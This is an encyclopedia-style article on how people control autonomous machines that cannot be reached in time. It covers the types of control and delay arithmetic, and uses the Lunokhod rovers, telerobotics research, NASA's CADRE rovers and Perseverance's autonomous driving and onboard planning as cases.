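# Human control of autonomous systems without real-time communication

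## What it means to control a machine that cannot be reached in time

Human control of autonomous systems without real-time communication means directing machines that people cannot instruct while they act. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task for some time without human instructions. Examples include a Mars rover, a robot submarine under an ice shelf, a naval mine, a driverless taxi and a software agent that works through the night. People do most of the controlling beforehand, when they choose the goal, set limits, write a fallback (what the machine does when contact fails or the plan no longer fits) and accept the remaining risk. The machine's software then selects actions within those bounds, which is all that "deciding" means for a machine.

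*Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) uses NASA's definition of autonomy, the ability "to achieve goals while operating independently of external control". This definition requires independence only in operation, so a spacecraft can meet it fully even if a team on Earth chose all its goals.

### Four kinds of control

Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, pointed out that "control" can mean to check something or to commandeer it, and that an engineer may picture sensors and actuators while a lawyer pictures a grant of authority. The standards body that defined the levels of driving automation avoided the word and listed what the driver and the system each do at every level. This approach is also useful for machines out of reach, where the list should show when a person acts.

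In live control, a person sees what is happening and can respond in time to affect the outcome, as when driving a car. Teleoperation, which means continuously steering a distant machine by hand, is also live control if the link is fast enough.

In delayed control, commands take effect only after a wait, which makes it easy to overcorrect. Someone using a shower at the end of a long pipe, for example, turns the tap further because the water is still cold, and scalding water arrives half a minute later. Small adjustments with pauses between them work better. Engineers can also use supervisory control, in which a computer on the machine makes the fast corrections while a person sets the goals and checks the results.

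Pre-set control consists of the goals, limits and rules that someone gives a system before leaving it to operate. A cook who sets an oven to 180 degrees for ninety minutes and goes out has pre-set control of the oven. If the dinner guests then cancel, the oven keeps cooking because the cook is not there to turn it off.

Indirect control comes from a machine's design, testing and built-in rules. A kettle that boils dry switches itself off without any action from the person who filled it, because years earlier an engineer designed every kettle of that model to do so.

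Pre-set and indirect control both happen in advance, so people easily confuse them. They differ in how much the person knew. The cook was thinking of one dish on one evening, whereas the kettle's designer had to allow for every kitchen the kettle might be used in.

### Firlej and Taeihagh's typology

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, classified types of human control by reading United States policy on weapons and driverless vehicles. Their main sources were the Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, the Transportation Department's 2018 guidance on automated vehicles, and state traffic laws. They hoped to avoid arguments over what "autonomy" means and to look instead for where a human acts. They define direct control as a person's ability to decide what the system does as it operates. Indirect control is built into the design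 to give people grounds for trusting the machine. The last column below is an addition to their scheme.

| Type | What people do | Example | If no command can arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: in the loop | Operate the system continuously | A driver at the wheel | Gone |
| Direct: on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | A safety driver in a test car | The override comes too late |
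| Direct: remote | Either of the above, over a link | California's remote operators for driverless cars | Gone |
| Indirect: by design | Make the system reliable and predictable before use | Software testing, legal review of a new weapon | Remains |
| Indirect: by "ethical code" | Choose principles for accidents that nobody can avoid | Rules for an inevitable crash | Remains |

For weapons, "in the loop" usually means that the machine may fire only on a human command, which requires much less human involvement than the continuous operation in the first row.

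The typology has no category for orders given for a particular mission. In one of the paper's examples, people help define which targets "Weapon A" may select and engage. The weapon then picks the specific target, and nobody can override the choice. Firlej and Taeihagh class this as "human-out-the-loop", which they define as operation without any human input or interaction. But people did provide input, and it may well have settled most of what the weapon could do. It came too early to count as direct control and was too specific to one operation to count as design.

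The 2012 directive, in a clause cited as an example of direct control, requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time its commander intended. If it can't, it must either break off or ask an operator for further input. The weapon needs a communication link to ask for input but not to break off, so the option to break off is a pre-set rule, even though the clause is classed as "finger on the button" control.

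Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, come closer to describing pre-set control. They study robots and AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Alongside the familiar loops, they describe a "human-in-command" mode, in which people define goals, safety limits, rules of engagement and escalation thresholds, and the machine operates only within them. But they have in mind policy-makers setting strategy in a crisis, not an engineer writing tomorrow's plan for one vehicle. They also list the human role in their fully automated mode as "None", even though the system runs within constraints and fallbacks that somebody defined in advance.

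### Distance, water, jamming and a busy operator

Distance is the simplest reason a command fails to arrive in time, because no radio signal can travel faster than light. NASA's *Space Communications* gives a one-way delay of about four minutes to Mars at its closest and around 24 at its farthest. Both figures look rounded up. NASA puts the closest approach at 35 million miles, which light covers in just over three minutes, and ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?* (2020) gives a range of 3 to 22 minutes. Either way, engineers can calculate the delay years ahead.

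The second cause is a medium that blocks radio. Seawater absorbs most radio frequencies within a few metres, and rock does much the same. In space, the Sun can block signals. It comes between Earth and Mars about every 26 months, and charged particles near it distort even signals that pass to one side. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* that a crew would face one disruption of two to three weeks. A relay spacecraft well to the side of the Sun could carry messages around it, adding roughly five minutes each way. Teams that run robots on Mars mostly put them in a planned safe mode and wait. A proposed Mercury lander would face a longer silence. According to Amini and colleagues, it would have to work through the night there without contact for six weeks.

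Deliberate interference does not follow a predictable schedule. A jammer transmits noise on the machine's frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out commands. This causes link loss, the state in which a system no longer receives commands, which can also result from a fault or terrain. These three causes can be hard for the system to distinguish, so it often has to use the same fallback for all of them.

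In the fourth case, the link works but no human is free to respond. California's rules, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe them, let each remote operator watch several driverless cars, which works only if the cars don't all need help at once. Sharma and Pursiainen add that a steady stream of alerts can itself slow an operator down. Long missions face the same shortage over several years, even on the Moon, which a radio signal reaches in little more than a second. Intrepid, a proposed lunar rover, would have to cover 1,800 kilometres in four years. Its planners could allow a manual intervention no more than once every 6 to 16 kilometres, or about 110 to 300 times in total.

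### The time inequality

All four causes lead to the same test. The decision has to happen on board if

time before harm < round-trip delay + the person's decision time.

The round-trip delay is the time from sending a command to seeing its effect, leaving out the person's thinking time. A warning makes the same two journeys in the opposite order: the picture of the hazard travels to the person, and the command travels back. (Braking takes time too, so real margins are thinner than the arithmetic below.)

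If a rover on the Moon is 10 seconds from an obstacle, the signal's round trip at the speed of light takes about 2.6 seconds, which leaves someone on Earth 7.4 seconds to look at the picture and send a command to stop. If that takes five seconds, the rover stops with 2.4 seconds to spare. Continuous steering is harder than a single stop because it needs constant corrections, each based on an old picture. ASU News describes the Moon's delay as enough to make continuous control "difficult to impossible". Relays and ground computers add more delay, and NASA gives 6 to 10 seconds for VIPER, its lunar rover. A 6-second delay would leave the operator four seconds to react to the same obstacle, and a 10-second delay would leave none.

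Round-trip communication with Mars takes at least 8 minutes, by NASA's figures. If a rover photographs an obstacle 10 seconds before hitting it, the picture reaches Earth 3 minutes and 50 seconds after the collision. Even if the round trip took only the minimum set by the speed of light, a little over six minutes, the picture would arrive too late for any operator to prevent the collision, however fast they reacted.

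People can also increase the left-hand side of the inequality by slowing the machine down. If a rover can see an obstacle ten metres off, its safe speed under remote decision is ten metres divided by the right-hand side. That allows about 1.3 metres per second on the Moon with five seconds for thought, but only about two centimetres per second on Mars, even with no time for thought. A rover can stop and wait, but a descending lander cannot, and neither could the Impactor spacecraft of NASA's Deep Impact mission, which had to hit a comet 7 kilometres across at 10 kilometres per second. Amini and colleagues explain that nobody could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit from the ground beforehand, so the spacecraft had to do its own final navigation. The inequality also applies to missed opportunities like this one, where the "harm" would have been missing the comet.

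A machine must sense and choose on the spot when events are both too fast for its controllers to reply and too uncertain to script in advance. When events are predictable, a person can make the decisions beforehand and send them up as a timed list of commands, as controllers did for early probes such as Mariner 6 and 7. The machine can then carry out the commands on board without working anything out itself.

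The same problem can arise with a machine close at hand. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that the slowness of human action may nullify our control, and gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. The transmission delay in that car is practically zero, and the driver crashes because his decision time is too long. Decision time also includes the time needed to notice that something is wrong. Wiener imagined the owner of an automatic bottle factory, set for maximum output, who goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped production at any time during those months, but he didn't know he needed to.

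The inequality is also a fair test of whether "on the loop" control is real. Firlej and Taeihagh compare Weapon A with "Weapon B", which differs only in that a person may veto its choice of target within a very restricted time. If that time is shorter than the delay plus the person's thinking time, the person cannot veto the target in time, and the two weapons are in practice the same.

### What the machine still gets from people

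A machine that people cannot reach in time still acts on the goals, limits and fallbacks they gave it. The Curiosity rover on Mars has software called AEGIS that picks rocks for its laser without contacting Earth, using scientists' criteria for a good target. Amini and colleagues report that it hit the preferred kind of outcrop over 93% of the time, compared with 24% for blind aiming.

This dependence makes mistakes in the orders more serious. Wiener argued that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one we really want. He also rejected the view that a machine can produce only what people put into it. The draughts-playing programs of his day learned to beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. People may not foresee what a machine they built will do, which is one reason governments dispute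 whether pre-set control is enough for weapons.

Fallbacks need the same care, since even the cautious ones have drawbacks. Anyone who programs a machine to stop and wait for instructions has to know the consequences of waiting. For example, losing four days of engine thrust made the Dawn probe 26 days late to its first planned orbit around the dwarf planet Ceres.

Human input enters at six points:

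1. Design. Engineers decide what the machine can sense and do, and which built-in limits it cannot override.
2. Testing. People try the machine out, and for weapons lawyers review it as well. Firlej and Taeihagh cite the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found conventional testing inadequate for software that learns and adapts.
3. Mission planning. Someone who knows the place and the day sets the goal, the limits and the fallback for this one task. It is the step missing from the 2020 typology.
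4. Activation. This is the moment after which the system acts without further approval, and so the last at which a person can simply decline to start.
5. Late commands. An order from Earth cannot save a Mars rover from a rock 10 seconds ahead, but it can change where the rover drives tomorrow.
6. Review afterwards. People read the records and change the design or the next plan, provided that the machine kept records and that they reach someone. California required driverless cars to store data from the period just before a crash.

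## Driving on the Moon from Earth: control through a delay of seconds

The Soviet Union landed two rovers on the Moon, Lunokhod 1 in November 1970 and Lunokhod 2 in January 1973. Military officers near Simferopol in Crimea drove them by radio. Lunokhod 1 had eight wheels, weighed 756 kilograms and was about 2.2 metres long. The signal took 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which was short enough for teleoperation but delayed every correction.

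### Five people to drive one rover

Vyacheslav Dovgan (2019), one of the drivers, recalled in *We Don't Need Reckless On the Moon* that doctors examined more than 40 officers in 1968 and that 14 remained after the tests and interviews. They practised on a hectare of imitation lunar ground with a full-size model of the rover. A cable connected the model to the control room, and engineers had built the Moon's signal delay into the system.

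Each crew had a commander, a driver, a navigator, a flight engineer who watched the rover's condition, and an operator who kept its narrow-beam antenna pointed at Earth. If the rover tilted or turned too far, the beam could miss Earth and the pictures would stop. The work was so tense that crews relieved each other every two hours.

The radio link could not carry ordinary television, so the rover sent one still picture every 3.2, 5.76, 10.88 or 21.12 seconds, as the crew chose. Drivers could make out detail up to eight or nine metres ahead, and beyond that everything merged. A transparent film over the screen showed where the wheels would pass, with marks at 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres. Confirmation that the rover had carried out a command took 4.1 seconds to appear.

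In *Lunokhod-1 Soviet Lunar Surface Vehicle*, a RAND Corporation report, Kassel (1971) calculated the rover's speed from press accounts because Soviet publications never gave it. In one account, the rover took 27 seconds to cover 7 metres, or 0.93 kilometres per hour. To check whether that was plausible, Kassel used the Soviet authors' figure of five seconds between an event on the Moon and the crew's response. If the rover could safely travel one metre without control in that time, its speed limit would be 0.7 kilometres per hour, which is close to the first figure. A second gear was about twice as fast, but crews seldom used it. Including stops, average speeds ranged from 0.01 to 0.17 kilometres per hour.

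At 0.93 kilometres per hour, the rover would move 0.8 metres between pictures at the shortest interval and 5.5 metres at the longest. Dovgan gives 2.3 to 8.3 metres, perhaps because he includes the signal delay and the driver's reaction. At his upper figure, a rover could travel almost as far as its driver could see clearly before the driver saw anything new.

Crews therefore drove in short runs. Although they steered the rover by hand, it could drive straight for a set time or turn through a set angle without further commands. It also stopped by itself if it leaned too far, if its motors strained, or if no command arrived for a certain time.

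According to Kassel's account of the training records, most dangerous situations arose when drivers misjudged the size or distance of an obstacle. The cameras were mounted at about waist height, which probably made those judgments harder. Smithsonian magazine's *The Day a Soviet Moon Rover Refused to Stop* reports that Lunokhod 2's communications team later recommended mounting them at least six feet up on future rovers.

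The magazine's account draws on a declassified technical report from 1973. Repeated testing before launch had shortened the life of Lunokhod 2's communications system, and the drivers made up for it by going faster. In February 1973 they saw a crater ahead and sent a stop command, but the pictures kept shifting. The rover stopped only after they repeated the command three times. Engineers traced the fault to a signal scrambler in the radio. At first speed, the rover travels another metre while a driver waits 4.1 seconds for confirmation before trying again.

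Dovgan was at the controls on 9 May 1973 when Lunokhod 2, whose navigation system had failed, got into a crater. Crews had escaped from craters before by closing the solar panel and climbing out. This time they had orders to leave it open, for fear that the electronics would overheat. The panel scooped up sticky dust, the batteries charged poorly, and by Dovgan's account the signals stopped on 11 May. The 1973 report dates the end to 10 May, after the temperature inside had reached 47°C, and stresses that the transmitters were past their warranty. It isn't clear which fault was decisive. The signal delay played little part in either account, since nobody had to decide about the panel within seconds.

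Lunokhod 1 drove 10.5 kilometres in ten months. Estimates of the distance Lunokhod 2 drove in four months range from 36.4 kilometres, in the American Astronomical Society's *This Month in Astronomical History* (2022), to Dovgan's 42 kilometres. The Apollo astronauts, who sat in their rovers and had no delay, could drive at 18 kilometres per hour, nine times Lunokhod 1's top speed.

The chief designer of the craft that delivered Lunokhod 1 thought the rover was suitable only for the Moon. He said a Mars vehicle would have to decide for itself how to get past obstacles, and controllers on Earth should intervene only in an emergency.

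### Move-and-wait

Before either Lunokhod flew, Sheridan and Ferrell, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured how delay affects an operator. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they timed people doing a simple task with a remote gripper at delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Delay slowed the operators, but they completed the task, which some engineers had assumed would be impossible.

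Most operators found the same method without prompting. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) describes it as a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which the operator makes a movement, stops until its result appears, and then makes the next one. Each movement is "open-loop", meaning the operator gets no feedback while making it.

This makes the time needed predictable, because every wait costs about the same. In its simplest form the prediction is

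T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of corrective moves for which the operator has to wait, d is the round-trip delay and r is the operator's reaction time. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds without delay and needs four corrections, and the operator reacts in 0.2 seconds. With a delay of 1.0 second it takes 10 + 4 × 1.2 = 14.8 seconds. With 2.1 seconds it takes 19.2, and with 3.2 seconds it takes 23.6.

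Both T₀ and N come from trials without delay, so an engineer can use workbench tests to estimate how long a job on the Moon will take. According to the formula, a designer who can't shorten the delay can still save time by making each move more accurate, so that fewer corrections are needed, or by letting the machine make some corrections itself.

Operators need to start waiting for feedback even at short delays. Penin and Matsumoto (2002) report in *Teleoperation With Time Delay* that Ferrell and his co-workers found continuous coordination breaking down at a delay of 0.3 seconds. Their explanation comes from control theory. A correction normally reduces an error, but if the error swings back and forth and the correction arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the wrong direction. This happens with a 0.3-second delay when the cycle lasts 0.6 seconds, and with the Moon's 2.6-second delay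 when it lasts 5.2 seconds. An operator who wants to steer continuously on the Moon therefore has to make corrections much more slowly than that.

Users of a surgical-research robot developed the same habit. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* was meant to study continuous movement with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, but subjects began to move and pause in early trials, so the experimenters imposed a time limit and a set pace to prevent it. Control engineers have also adopted the idea deliberately. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) added an "act-and-wait" scheme to a human operator's commands to stabilise remote driving.

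How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the machine responds. O'Brien (1996), in *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics*, compared a robot that takes about half a minute to respond to a command with one that takes half a second. A two-second delay hardly affects the slow robot but overwhelms the fast one. The Lunokhods could manage with so little information partly because they were slow and a driver could always stop and look.

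### Supervisory control and predictive displays

Move-and-wait is reliable but inefficient. Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues measured this inefficiency in *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, using NASA's humanoid robot, Robonaut. The robot had to grasp a fixed handrail of the type astronauts use. An operator controlled it manually with and without a two-second delay, and then the robot attempted the task using its own cameras and grasping program.

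| Who controlled the grasp | Time to complete (s) | Time in contact (s) | Greatest force (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, no delay | 25 | 10 | 117 |
| Operator, 2-second delay | 48 | 23 | 137 |
| Robot's own program | 35 | 25 | 28 |

By the formula above, the extra 23 seconds correspond to ten or eleven waits. At the eight-minute minimum delay that NASA gives for Mars, ten waits would make this 25-second job take about 80 minutes, which is one reason Mars teams send a day's orders in advance. The robot's program, whose corrections were not subject to the delay, was slower than an operator working without delay but pressed on the handrail with about a quarter of the force.

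That is the idea behind supervisory control, which MIT researchers were already testing in 1966. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966) simulated a pair of fingers and a block on a computer screen. The operator had to pick up the block and put it into a hole. He could steer the fingers himself or switch on one of three programs: one to grip and lift the block, one to search for the hole, and one to lower and release the block. While a program ran, it used simulated touch sensors and overrode the operator's steering, but he could switch it off at any time.

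McCandlish found some advantage in the programs when the task was hard to do by direct control, though he had only three subjects, all friends of his. Seeing the task only intermittently did not seem to make them worse at it, and he suggested that a low-capacity link might be enough. The Lunokhod crews later worked with a similarly intermittent view, from occasional still pictures.

Ferrell and Sheridan set out the general method, supervisory control, in a 1967 article. The method reduces N in the formula because one instruction covers many small moves that the machine corrects by itself. The operator still waits, but only at the end of each larger task.

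The supervisor has to trust the machine during that task. O'Brien summarises Sheridan's conditions for this: each task should accomplish a large enough part of the overall goal, disturbances should not come too quickly, and the machine must be trustworthy. If the supervisor has to check every movement, most of the saving disappears.

A predictive display also reduces waiting by showing the operator a computer model of the robot that responds to commands at once, while the real robot follows seconds later. On the screen, the operator can line up the gripper with a handle without waiting to see each real movement. Designers may draw the model over the delayed video or put the two on separate screens. Overlaying them makes differences between them easy to spot, although Penin and Matsumoto warn that a poor match stresses the operator.

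The prediction is only as accurate as the model. If a real handle is a few centimetres from its place in the model, a movement that looks perfect on the screen may drive the real robot into it. But if the model were perfect, a programmer could write the whole task in advance, without an operator. Engineers call this the Roseborough dilemma. In practice the model is accurate enough for large movements, and the robot deals with small mismatches itself, for example by giving way slightly when it touches something.

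The German experiment ROTEX tried this combination in orbit in 1993. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues write in *Telerobotics* that it used a predictive display and local sensing across a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds, and that this delay ruled out sending the forces on the robot back to the operator's hand. Hambuchen and colleagues report that a Japanese satellite experiment in 1999 did achieve such force feedback across about 7 seconds, for sliding and peg-in-hole tasks, so the limit depended partly on the controller and the task.

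Sheridan reviewed three decades of this work in 1993 and recommended predictive displays for delays above about half a second, provided that the operator's movements are slow, mostly below one cycle per second. Penin and Matsumoto found his review well documented but too short, and said it covered predictive displays and supervisory control more than force feedback. They divided the methods roughly by delay: force feedback for short delays, predictive displays for several seconds, and supervisory control for several minutes. Robonaut's automatic grasp suggests that supervisory control is also useful for delays much shorter than a minute.

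### How fast an error can grow

A rover's operator can wait because a stopped rover usually stays where it is. With a hovering craft or a pole balanced on end, small errors grow while the operator waits. Around 2000, control theorists worked out how much information it takes to stabilise such unstable systems, a result known as the data-rate theorem.

Suppose the error multiplies by a factor a at every step, apart from corrections and outside disturbances:

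next error = a × present error + correction + disturbance.

If an error grows by a factor a greater than 1 each step, the link has to carry more than log₂ a bits per step. An error that doubles each second therefore requires more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit per second. If a machine has several independent errors at once, the link has to carry more than the sum of the amounts for the errors that grow.

Suppose the controller knows only that a machine is somewhere within a strip 8 centimetres wide. A second later, this uncertainty has doubled to 16 centimetres. With one bit, the controller can learn which half of the strip the machine is in, which only brings the width back to 8 centimetres. Any new disturbance then widens it, so one bit per second is not quite enough. Two bits narrow the strip to 4 centimetres, which leaves room for some disturbance.

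A fixed delay does not change the minimum number of bits, because a controller given the error's growth rate can calculate ahead. But it cannot account for a disturbance until data about it arrives. If an error doubles every second, a disturbance that displaces the machine by 1 centimetre grows by a factor of 2^2.6, to about 6 centimetres, in the 2.6 seconds before the earliest correction from Earth arrives. Sending more bits doesn't help, since they all arrive after the same delay.

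This also gives a value for the left-hand side of the time inequality. If the machine fails once the error reaches a metre, a crew has log₂ 100, or about 6.6, seconds to correct a 1-centimetre disturbance. A crew with Lunokhod's five-second response would act when the error was 32 centimetres, but one that took seven seconds would act too late, at 128 centimetres. Over an eight-minute round trip to Mars, the error would double 480 times, growing by a factor with 145 digits, which no machine could tolerate however good the link.

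The theorem assumes that the controller knows exactly how errors grow, that the growth factor stays constant, and that disturbances have a known maximum size. It also assumes that the link delivers every bit correctly, that both ends can do any calculation they need, and that the motors are strong enough for any correction. Real machines have weaker motors and noisier links, and a human operator takes time to think, so engineers should treat the theorem's result as a minimum. Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the error stays finite, and a finite error may still be far too large for the machine to survive.

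For a parked rover the growth factor is 1, and log₂ 1 is zero, so in principle any steady link is enough, however slow. This is consistent with both McCandlish's result and the Lunokhods' 20-second pictures. It holds less well for a rover on a loose slope, which may slide during the delay. For an unstable process, supervisory control puts the sensor, the computer and the motor on the same machine, where the delay is tiny.

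### CADRE: three rovers and one instruction

CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) is a NASA project to send three suitcase-size rovers to the Moon. Controllers on Earth will give the rovers goals instead of steering them. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example command "explore this region", which the rovers' software has to turn into individual drives and measurements.

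The delay is no longer than it was for the Lunokhods, and the main reason to automate is the number of machines. Controllers usually write a timed list of activities for a spacecraft, but Rabideau and colleagues consider this impractical for a team of rovers that heat up, run low on power or drop out at different times. Lunokhod needed a crew of five for one rover, and steering three in formation would take three crews, who would also have to coordinate with each other.

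The rovers and a base station on the lander choose a leader among themselves. The software reconsiders the choice every ten seconds and favours the machine furthest from its heat and power limits, but it changes leader only when the difference is large. Another machine keeps a copy of the leader's information. If the leader fails, planning should resume within ten seconds.

The leader plans for all the rovers, but each rover checks its own condition before and during a task. It can delay or abandon a task that would break one of its limits, even if the leader's plan includes it. This matters when the leader's information is out of date. The radio links between the rovers can also have delays, and Rabideau and colleagues acknowledge that a late "abort" message could leave the rovers acting without coordination for a while. They suspect no design can fully avoid this.

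People still set the region, the heat and power limits, and the schedule for sleeping and waking. A timer outside the planning software's control shuts down every machine at 25 and 55 minutes past each hour. The planner can decide which rover drives where, but it cannot extend a working period, even if a measurement is nearly finished. The timer is a very strict form of pre-set control because people fix the shutdown times in advance.

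The rovers are to map the Moon's surface and then drive in formation while using radar to look underground. NASA plans to run the experiments for about 14 Earth days, during one period of lunar daylight, at Reiner Gamma on the western edge of the Moon's near side. Kanjumba (2026) writes that no human will approve each turn.

CADRE had not flown by early October 2026. It is to travel on IM-3, an Intuitive Machines lander whose launch window NASA had earlier expected to extend into early 2026. In May, Intuitive Machines (2026) still described the landing as planned, and in September Kanjumba gave the launch date as late 2026. *La missione IM*, on the Italian news site Astrospace.it, now puts it in 2027. JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the rovers, lists the mission as "Future" on its *CADRE* page. So far, the evidence that the rovers can organise themselves as a team comes from tests on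 Earth.

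## Perseverance on Mars: a day's orders sent in advance

Perseverance is a one-ton NASA rover that landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. A signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to reach it, but its controllers usually wait much longer for a result. Rabideau and Benowitz (2017), in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*, explain that the team has few opportunities to communicate with the rover and so must send instructions for one or more Martian days (sols) at a time. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. The delay in the time inequality is therefore often a day or more for Perseverance.

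### One command cycle

A cycle starts when pictures and measurements from the rover reach Earth. Engineers at JPL, which operates the rover, check where it is, what condition it is in and how much of the last plan it completed.

Scientists and engineers then agree on what to do next, though they sometimes want different things. In March 2025 the scientists wanted to grind a patch on the rock Great Mountain, although its surface was more uneven than the engineers' guidelines allowed. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team accepted the risk. The prongs that steady the drill slipped early on, so the rover stopped drilling and the scientists didn't get their patch. A slip like this rarely damages the rover, but recovering from it often takes a sol or more.

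Next, the team turns the aims into commands. Rover drivers study the terrain and draw a route as a series of waypoints, fixed places where the rover starts a new set of instructions. The waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. Other engineers plan the arm's movements. Copilot, a scheduling program on Earth, helps fit the activities together. In *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*, Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) expected it to make planning faster.

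Before sending the plan, engineers simulate it. The schedulers on the ground and on the rover share a core algorithm, so the team can predict what the rover may do with a given plan. But conditions on Mars do not always match the team's assumptions. The rover's first attempt to drill a core failed because the rock was unexpectedly brittle and crumbled to powder (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026, *Planetary Exploration 3.0*).

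NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large radio antennas, then transmits the commands. Once the plan becomes active, the rover carries it out alone, and the team learns the result at a later contact. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) counts 384 plans over 656 sols up to September 2025, or one every 1.7 sols.

This way of working wastes many days. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) cites a study of three Curiosity science campaigns. The study classed 48% of the sols as "low productivity", meaning they did not contribute significantly to the mission's objectives. To waste fewer days, the team can let the rover do more within each plan.

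### AutoNav: choosing a path between waypoints

People choose the waypoints, and a program on the rover, AutoNav, chooses the path between them. As the rover drives, pairs of cameras measure the distance to the ground ahead, much as two eyes do. AutoNav builds a map from the pictures, compares possible paths and picks one that avoids hazards and any "keep-out zones" that drivers on Earth have marked. Another program, visual odometry, tracks features on the ground from one picture to the next to measure how far the rover has moved, since its wheels may slip.

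The drivers choose how much freedom the rover gets on each drive. Maimone and colleagues list four modes and the distance the rover had covered in each by 11 December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance (km) | Share of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles and keep-out zones | 31.9 | 75% |
| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth, but stops at an obstacle | 0.3 | 0.6% |
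| Avoid keep-out zones | Steers around marked zones only | 0 | 0% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth | 9.9 | 23% |

In June 2021, for example, the rover stopped in front of a rock during a guarded drive (Mercer, 2026, *AI for Science*). In the first mode, it would have looked for a way around the rock.

Maimone and colleagues also write that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously, which doesn't match the 75% in their table. The higher figure may include drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but did not steer by the map. *NASA Mars Rover Sets Record That Was 15 Years In The Making* (Leong, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, far below either. Perseverance has a second computer and a special chip to process its pictures, so it can map the ground quickly. It averaged 93 metres per hour when steering itself and 82 when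 following a path from Earth, although the drivers may have reserved paths from Earth for harder ground. On 19 June 2025 it drove a record 411.7 metres in one sol, steering itself for 403 of them.

AutoNav works within limits set by people, and those limits can stop it altogether. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav could not drive it onto slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit engineers had based on the worst results of a test rover in pure sand. For two months in spring 2024, steep or rocky ground made AutoNav driving impossible. The team ran thousands of simulations and relaxed the limits. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) gives the new tilt limit as 24 degrees.

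On long drives, errors in the rover's estimate of its position add up. In February 2026 the rover began correcting the estimate itself by comparing its pictures with a map made from orbit. The calculation runs on a processor from the Ingenuity helicopter's base station. Radiation has damaged the processor's memory, so engineers had the rover repeat the calculation and accept an answer only when two results agreed to within about 10 centimetres. On the first full use, one attempt failed and the next two agreed.

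On 11 October 2026 the rover's total reached 45.22 kilometres, which passed Opportunity's record for driving on another world.

### The On Board Planner

For more than two and a half years after landing, people also set the start time for each of Perseverance's activities. They could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they overestimated and added a margin. When an activity finished early, the rover sat idle until the next start time. This wasted energy as well as time, because the rover uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake.

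On 5 October 2023 the team began letting the On Board Planner, a program on the rover, decide when each activity happens. People still send the list of activities, with each one's priority and constraints, such as a latest start time or another activity that must come first. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that the planner takes activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already scheduled.

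Suppose the team wants a set of pictures, which should take 40 minutes, and then a drive. With fixed times, they might schedule the pictures for 10:00 and the drive for 11:00. If the pictures are finished at 10:35, the rover waits 25 minutes. With the planner, they can allow the drive to start at any time from 10:30 to 11:30. Software that checks the plan once a second can then start the drive when the pictures are finished, whether that is at 10:35 or 11:20, provided that the motors are warm and the other conditions hold.

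If the rover were still taking pictures at 11:30, though, it would miss the drive. Chien advises setting a cutoff for the earlier activity, so that the rover stops taking pictures at, say, 11:25, even if it hasn't finished. The operators have to foresee this conflict when they write the plan, because the cutoff is one of the constraints they send.

Small shifts like these don't need a new schedule. The planner makes a new one when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, when one ends much earlier or later than expected, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. It did so 10,688 times in the 656 sols that Chien counted, or about 16 times per sol. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives a range of 5 to 55.

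The planner has to be simple because the rover's main computer is slow and also runs other critical programs. Reich and Chien estimate that a modern phone has 50 times as much computing power. In their model of the planner's running time, one term grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the number makes that term eight times as large. The planner therefore considers only a limited set of activities at once. According to JPL (2022), this set must be large enough to hold all the mandatory activities, and optional ones join it as space becomes available.

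The planner never moves an activity it has already placed, which also saves computing time but can produce a worse schedule. Suppose an important picture could go in the morning or the afternoon, and a less important drive fits only in the morning. If the planner has already put the picture in the morning, it can't fit the drive in, even though moving the picture to the afternoon would make room for both. Operators who know the order in which the planner places activities can avoid some of these losses.

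JPL introduced the planner's freedoms in two stages. In the first, activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time, but their order stayed the same. In the second, the planner could also reorder activities within the operators' limits, extend drives and add optional activities.

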